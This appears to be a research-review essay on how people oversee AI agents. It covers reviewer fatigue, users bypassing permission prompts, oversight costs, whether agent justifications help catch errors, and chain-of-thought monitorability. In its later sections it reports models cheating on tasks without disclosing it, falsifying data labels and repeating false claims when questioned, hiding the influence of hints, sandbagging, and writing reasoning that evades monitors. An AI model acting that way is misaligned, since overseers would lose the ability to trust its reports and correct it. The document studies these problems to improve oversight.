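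| Reviewing capacity | Actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing some of the actions. According to the model, a manager in the database job with a capacity of 25 who reviews all 400 actions in order has a 20 per cent chance of catching a mistake in the last few. If the manager reviews only the four irreversible actions, the chance is 100 per cent for each. But the manager then won't know about the 30 records the agent skipped at midday unless the request to erase the old database mentions them.

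These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and says that the result follows from that assumption. A reviewer who tired slowly, or recovered over lunch, might do best by reviewing everything. The set of actions was also unusual, since Turan chose many hard cases and two thirds of them were dangerous. The guard was weak on these cases, which is partly why so many dangerous actions got through even at the best setting. Turan therefore claims only that the safest amount of review is below the maximum, not that the percentages would hold elsewhere.

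Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, as Turan's model predicts, but their catch rates were much lower than the model's. In the model, a fresh reviewer misses nothing, whereas the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 prompts, their catch rate was well below the lowest rate the model allows.

Suppose instead that the manager catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5 per cent after that. If one of the 400 actions is dangerous and is equally likely to come at any point, a manager who reviews all of them has a 6.5 per cent chance of catching it. A manager who reviews only 50 has a 17 per cent chance if the dangerous action is among them. The manager will probably miss it either way, but reviewing only 50 is safer if the selection includes the dangerous action more than about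 38 per cent of the time.

Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. Until someone measures one, a firm has no good basis for setting the manager's limit at either 25 or 250 requests a day.

### How overseers cut the reading

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched to a mode that bypasses them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Users can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do less damage. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability.

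*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, since people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

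Other overseers keep some control but read less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards.

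Reviewing the results was still slow. Developers took longer to understand code they had not written themselves, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When the agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review all of its code again, because it might have changed something else. If one review takes ten minutes and the agent needs three corrections, the developer spends 40 minutes reviewing.

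So the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know, where they were least able to spot its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they were no judge of the language.

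By contrast, another developer approved serious projects line by line, because colleagues relied on this developer to know how the code worked. The interviews cannot show how common either habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before agents took on many of the longer tasks they now do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what reviewers did, rather than interviews, to study a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing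 them. Each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People still reviewed more pull requests in total, because there were many more to review. But the typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

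This is the closest evidence here to a field measurement of reviewing capacity. When the load doubled, the typical reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Silent approval is an imperfect sign of carelessness, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong. Still, it would be surprising if reviewers had read twice as many changes with the same care and found nothing more to say.

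The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier work did not rise, and developers showed no clear tendency to open extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

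AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also said that larger and more numerous pull requests added to their burden, which could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

Some of the harm to the overseer may appear only after years of supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities an overseer needs. People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, and so become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. A manager who has approved migrations for three years without doing one may no longer recognise a faulty date conversion.

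Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills, all of which takes staff time. They argue from existing research and do not measure how quickly overseers of AI agents lose their skills. They also draw on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent evidence of the problem.

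### The cost in money

An agent can write a justification far more cheaply than a person can read it. *Where AI agents pay off* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that a leading model cost about $30 per million output tokens in early July 2026. At that price, the agent's 400 justifications, roughly 53,000 tokens in total, cost about $1.60 to write. If the manager's time costs the firm $60 an hour, reading them once costs $168. The agent may also have to reason at length before writing each justification, but even 20 times as many tokens would cost only $32.

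McKinsey, a consulting firm, estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an agent that handles a customer service task in banking, and tokens 20 to 25 per cent. Variable costs rise with each run, so the estimate leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey notes that tokens cost more in work such as writing code, and that oversight may cost less where tasks are predictable. The percentages are only a rough guide, because McKinsey does not explain how it reached them and it advises companies on projects of this kind.

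When a bank uses an agent to take on new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20 per cent of runs. Suppose they review 15 per cent, and the average run costs 25 cents in tokens and 75 cents in oversight. Each review then costs $5, and reviewing every run would raise the average cost from $1 to $5.25. This calculation combines figures from two banking examples, so it illustrates the scale of the increase and does not predict any bank's costs.

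Human review can be the largest part of the cost and still be worth paying for. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey advises firms to reduce the number of cases that need human review and to simplify the remaining reviews, since many firms focus on the price of tokens only because it is easier to see.

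## Whether justifications help an overseer find errors

A justification is useful to an overseer if it makes the action easier to check and if the check gives a different result when the action is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

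Suppose the database agent wants to cancel the old hosting contract and claims this will cost nothing. The manager would need about 50 minutes to read the 12,000-word contract. If the agent cites clause 9.2 and links to it, the manager can check the claim in a minute. If the agent has misread the contract, the clause will mention a fee or deal with something else. Suppose the agent instead writes that hosting companies rarely charge long-standing customers for leaving. The manager can read that in seconds, but it would sound just as convincing if the contract imposed a fee of $20,000.

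The citation is not proof either, because a later clause might override clause 9.2, and a manager who reads only the cited line won't see that later clause.

One way to measure the second condition is to subtract the share of wrong answers that people accept from the share of right answers that they accept. This gap is zero for someone who accepts everything and 100 percentage points for someone who never makes a mistake. Accepting an AI system's wrong output is called overreliance. A justification that raises both shares equally makes people more trusting but no better at finding errors.

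### Cited passages and plausible explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared source text with explanations as aids for checking an AI system's work. They gave 162 people tables of facts that the system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30 per cent of the entries were wrong. Each person marked entries as correct or incorrect with one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, or an explanation from a language model asked to justify the entry.

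| Aid | Seconds per entry | Workload (0 to 20) | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 11.6 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 9.7 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 9.5 | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. People accepted right entries about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones with either the full article or the three paragraphs, but they took 13 seconds less per entry with the paragraphs. The paragraphs therefore met both conditions. People were faster still with the AI explanations, but the gap fell below 40 points because they accepted more than half of the wrong entries.

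Little of this difference showed up in overall accuracy, which was 86 per cent with the article, 83 with the paragraphs and 81 with the explanations, a spread small enough to be due to chance. Since 70 per cent of the entries were right, people who accepted almost everything still scored well. A firm whose agent is usually right could likewise fail to notice that its reviewers miss errors if it tracked only how often they reached the correct verdict.

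The experiment may have put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to defend the answer. The AI sometimes argued against a wrong entry anyway. Participants had good reason to trust what they thought was an independent check. They were also members of the public with little at stake, and professional data curators might have been more critical.

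When an entry was a list or a summary, people seemed to judge it less accurately with three paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, if the manager reads only clause 9.2, they will miss any later clause that overrides it.

The workload scores do not predict which aid helps people find errors. The paragraphs and the AI explanations in this study were about equally easy to use, but people accepted three times as many wrong entries with the explanations. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw full logs found the work more demanding and approved fewer forbidden actions, which suggests that vigilance takes effort.

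An aid's effect on error detection depends on which part of the work it takes over. Irons and colleagues cite older automation research in which people often benefited when a machine gathered information for them but became worse at noticing errors when it also recommended a decision. Spatola (2026) describes a similar pattern in his experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People who received direct answers relied on the system more over time and later missed even obvious errors.

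### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

An overseer usually has to check a series of actions, not just single facts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of this harder task, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser.

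In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could inspect its full trace. The person and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Nine of the twelve participants complained that the material was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

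The second study tried three shorter displays, with the full trace still available:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation display gave a short written account with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family did not want guest passes.

Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong outputs as wrong or unproven with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them.

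These results are only suggestive. Each display came with its own tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in the tasks shown with the specification. Participants also spent almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other displays. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the outputs were wrong.

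The researchers report their results as values of Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual results:

*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and *J* is a correction that shrinks the result slightly when the sample is small. When participants correctly identified a wrong output, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. With *s* at about 62 seconds and *J* at 0.97, *g* was 0.97 × (−41/62), or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Across all tasks, including those where people gave the wrong verdict, the new interface was only 12 seconds faster (*g* = −0.29).

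The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface. The two extra correct verdicts were on correct outputs, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

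But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6 (*g* = 0.85). The researchers suspect that the interface contributed to this false confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false.

With only 12 participants, the study was too small to tell whether the new interface helps people find errors or makes them worse at it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both the faster error-finding and the accuracy gain include zero, so there may be no true effect on either. The interval for confidence after a missed error starts at 0.01, just above zero. These calculations also treat the verdicts as independent, although the same 12 people gave all of them, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. Even if 24 different people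 had each judged one wrong output, catching 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent.

The researchers wrote the interface's annotations by hand, whereas a working product would have to generate them and might make new mistakes. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports on a study that compared strategies for overseeing computer-using agents. The study found that the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

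### When explanations reduce overreliance

Most experiments before language-model agents found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some found that they increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task. They ran five experiments with mazes, where they could make the task much harder while keeping the explanation easy to check.

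In the first study, 340 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which take a person a long time to solve, but where a highlighted line can still be followed fairly quickly.

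Later experiments supported this account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand. For example, a highlighted line takes less work to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer.

On this account, accepting an answer without checking can be sensible. Suppose the manager believes that one action in 50 contains a mistake that would take an hour to repair. If a check always finds the mistake, each check saves 72 seconds of repairs on average. A three-minute check isn't worth making, but it becomes worthwhile if a justification shortens it to 30 seconds. For an irreversible action the possible loss is much larger, so a longer check may also be worthwhile.

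However, Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their wrong explanations to contain a visible fault, such as a line through a maze wall. An agent about to erase the wrong backup can write several sensible paragraphs with no fault that obvious. The maze experiments show that people can use explanations that expose errors, but they don't show how often real agents produce such explanations.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people checked a language model's reasoning faster and more accurately in interactive formats than as a plain chain of thought. This is evidence that presentation matters, but not that seeing the reasoning helps people more than seeing only the answer.

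*LLM4Trust* (2026) compared how well people evaluated trustworthiness with and without explanations from a language model. Among 20 volunteers who answered 12 questions, the explanations raised accuracy by 29 per cent and confidence by 25 per cent. The benefit is large, but the people who ran the test had also developed the method behind the explanations. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the volunteers followed the reasoning or copied the conclusion of a model that was usually right.

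### Longer and more convincing explanations

A longer explanation can make people more confident in an answer without giving them better grounds for judging it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how often its answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

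Those experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so they do not show how an explanation's length affects someone supervising an agent over hundreds of actions. Such an overseer may not read the explanations at all. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

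*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on answers they could not easily check. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of support.

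| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the model's full reasoning produced the same 21-point gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, because people accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which an overseer might prefer if the agent is about to erase something. However, each group made only about 200 judgments, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

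Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time, more often than any other kind of support. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of its answers and were right in 56 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 67 per cent when they found it unhelpful. A firm that asks its reviewers which justifications they like may therefore choose the ones that make reviewers least critical.

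Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a more formal measure of whether justifications help. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. They then measure how often readers judge each group correctly with the justification, and take the average:

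*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

The groups are wrong answers that a reader would otherwise accept (FP) or reject (TN), and right answers that a reader would otherwise reject (FN) or accept (TP). All four count equally, so a reader who accepts everything scores 0.5 out of 1, even if the model is right 90 per cent of the time.

In a test with 19 students, justifications did not help. The students judged answers to competition maths problems correctly 83.6 per cent of the time without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one, a difference of about four verdicts in 152. Language models that had to give an immediate verdict on the same problems improved from 55 to 85 per cent when they saw the justifications, but the models also reached 85 per cent without justifications if they could reason before answering. Justifications may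 help most when a checker cannot do the work alone or has no time to.

Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers for the rest of their tests, so those results may not hold for people. In these tests, more accurate models did not write justifications that were easier to check. Training one small model on preferences between answers also made its errors harder to catch. Readers rejected 60 per cent of the wrong answers that a reader would otherwise accept, down from 72 per cent before the training. The researchers suggest that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

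### What helps people catch errors

Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting justifications in a different style did not make errors easier to catch. Wording that expressed the model's confidence more accurately did not help either. This appears to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues, but they studied human readers, while Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers. The two methods that worked both added outside information. For maths problems, a model compared its solution with other attempts and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used the results of an external fact-check.

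Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when the overseer has to find such evidence. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

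Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 of 71 cases, and they fixed the defect in 26 of those 35. They fixed it in 2 of the 36 cases where they produced no such evidence.

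This does not prove that the evidence caused the difference. Better programmers are more likely to think of the right test and to understand its result. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects, compared with 17 per cent for beginners. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, with success ranging from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the agent's explanations, so their study cannot show whether an agent that supplied the right test would have eliminated the difference.

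Still, the studies favour justifications that point to evidence the overseer can inspect directly, provided that this evidence would look different if the action were wrong. Evidence that addresses the particular mistake that matters also helps. There is weaker support for listing the agent's assumptions and giving the case against its action. The overseer's own confidence is a poor sign that an action is right. Length, a sensible-looking process and a list of passed checks are also poor signs, because an agent can supply all three for a bad action.

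A message that all the migration checks passed would give the manager very little information about the 30 records that the agent left out of the new database. The list of 30 pairs with their dates of birth would be far more useful, because the manager could check a few against the old database in a minute or two, even if the agent hadn't given its real reason for skipping the records.

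## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The manager can check a list of records to see whether the 30 customers were duplicates, but some questions can't be settled this way. For instance, the manager may want to know whether the agent that blamed the network for a postponed table will hide a failed check again. To find out, the manager needs to learn how the agent makes decisions, and the obvious source is the agent's own explanation.

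There is an argument that paying for such accounts is a waste:

1. An overseer asks for reasons to learn what produced an action, and so what the agent is likely to do next.
2. Stated reasons can teach the overseer this only if they are faithful.
3. Stated reasons are often unfaithful.
4. The overseer can't tell which ones are faithful by reading them.
5. So the overseer is paying for text that may mislead, and should spend the money on something else.

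The first premise is too narrow, since an overseer may want only evidence that the action was acceptable. But if the overseer does want to predict the agent, the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a monitor can follow a chain of thought that is not fully faithful. In their example, an agent that knows 2 × 2 = 4 leaves this step out of a long multiplication. The omission makes its chain of thought less than fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. They also say that faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure in practice, which is why OpenAI, where they work, tracks monitorability instead.

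Even a false reason can help a monitor. If the agent blames the network mainly when a check has failed, the monitor can learn to treat that excuse as a warning.

This reply justifies some uses of an agent's reasoning but not others. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about chain-of-thought oversight should state which of three links the claim relies on: from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. They should also mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant that may give in to false claims of authority. Their hint study would support using a monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

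Similarly, the manager could use the agent's reasoning to choose which actions to inspect, but should not copy it into an incident report as the established cause.

The reply also doesn't prove that the reasoning is worth the trouble. In that hint study, a rule based only on the answers did as well as the monitor. To find out what the reasoning adds, researchers have to compare monitors with and without access to it.

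### How a hint test works

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, but they can give it a reason to change its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran such a test on two models in 2025. According to the Brazilian magazine article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These results support the third premise, at least for those models and hints.

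However, a model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a model might look for evidence supporting answer C because of the hint, then report that evidence accurately. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

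A mention doesn't prove faithfulness either. In Li and colleagues' study, 73 per cent of a selected set of reasoning texts mentioned the authority, but this doesn't show that the authority affected the answer in the way the text described.

Models also vary their answers by chance. Guan and colleagues therefore sample each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. Suppose a model answers C in 6 of the first 30 attempts and 24 of the second 30. The estimated effect of the hint is the difference between the two rates:

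24/30 − 6/30 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Some of the 24 answers would have been C even without the hint. The hint accounts for about 0.6/0.8 of the 24, or 18 answers, and the scoring takes this ratio into account.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of influenced answers and clears 90 per cent of uninfluenced ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none.

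Chance can still distort the result. If a hint has no effect, the estimate will be above zero about half the time, and the monitor is penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use some of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to calculate the score. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, an earlier method had shown monitorability falling late in training. Under the new method, too few questions qualified for the researchers to report a score, and they concluded that the apparent fall was noise.

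### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Hint tests are one part of the suite that OpenAI published in December 2025, which contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The suite has three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
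- Outcome-property tests use a property that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also gained more from reasoning for longer. But monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user.

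The reasoning probably helps because the same action can have several causes. The database log looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the rule about duplicates or dropped 30 awkward records to finish sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that a monitor that sees only the model's actions may be unable to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest failure.

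More text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, so the result may be peculiar to this test. But people checking facts about threatened animals also accepted far more wrong entries after reading an AI's explanation.

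### Asking the agent afterwards

An overseer who sees something odd will usually ask about it. OpenAI found that follow-up questions helped monitors, but helped less when the monitor saw only the new answer and not the new chain of thought.

Asking the same question repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new chains of thought improved the results further, on average, across the suite and four reasoning models. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user but revealed more in their reasoning about how to answer. But it tried only a few kinds of question.

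This is a problem for justifications requested on demand, because the manager normally sees only the agent's answer, not the chain of thought the agent produced while writing it. The firm would pay for both but read the less informative one. It could do better by having a monitor read the chain of thought. If the provider does not release that text, the manager should treat the answer as a claim to check. Requiring a set format would not recover what the agent left out.

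OpenAI's models still had access to their original reasoning when they were questioned. A firm that plans to question an agent in a later session should save the agent's reasoning, because otherwise the agent may have only the log to work from.

Direct questions have also failed in other tests. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating, meaning completing a task in unintended or unauthorised ways, attempted it. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and often did not reason about it in their chain of thought, so reading that would not always have revealed the attempts either.

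The system card for Astra describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so a manager who asked about one of these cases could not have relied on the reply. Apollo also warned that Astra often recognised that it was in a test, which makes the low rate weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

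### The decline in 2026

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested both models with its standard suite and the corrected scoring method, so the sampling problem that Guan and colleagues fixed is unlikely to explain the difference.

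Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed as length increased. Longer reasoning, which incurs a monitorability tax, might therefore recover some of the loss.

Longer reasoning would not fully restore an overseer's ability to monitor Astra. In two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The added information changed its answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". An overseer who read that rationale would have no reason to suspect that the added information had influenced the answer.

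The final answers were sometimes more revealing. In the test with the patient's opinion, Astra's answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra across the whole suite, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests and a few unusual cases. Monitors that saw everything generally scored lower. So the chain of thought isn't always the most accurate account available of a model's reasons, and an overseer should compare it with the answer where possible.

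In a programming test where the only way to succeed was to cheat, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer skimming hundreds of justifications would spot Sol's description much more easily.

Other measurements suggest why models write less. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's work, says that Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more without writing gives a monitor less to read. OpenAI found a similar increase when it switched off Astra's reasoning, but it has no current plans to offer that setting to customers.

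Even when a model needs a chain of thought to reach its answer, the text may leave out what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures, even though the monitor only has to determine whether a given influence was among the key factors, since a chain of thought can't reflect every detail of a model's computation. For example, an agent might need to write out the arithmetic for a copying schedule without writing down why it chose that schedule.

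Models have also become better at following instructions about their own reasoning, such as an instruction to use only lowercase letters. Researchers call this controllability and worry that a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for other purposes. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, compliance across 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The later tests of Astra looked at reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

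A model's ability to control its reasoning is not evidence that it uses that ability to deceive anyone. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in separate OpenAI tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's evidence of evasion by Astra comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A firm might reasonably prefer a better-behaved agent whose reasoning is harder to read, but it would then depend more on accurate tests of good behaviour.

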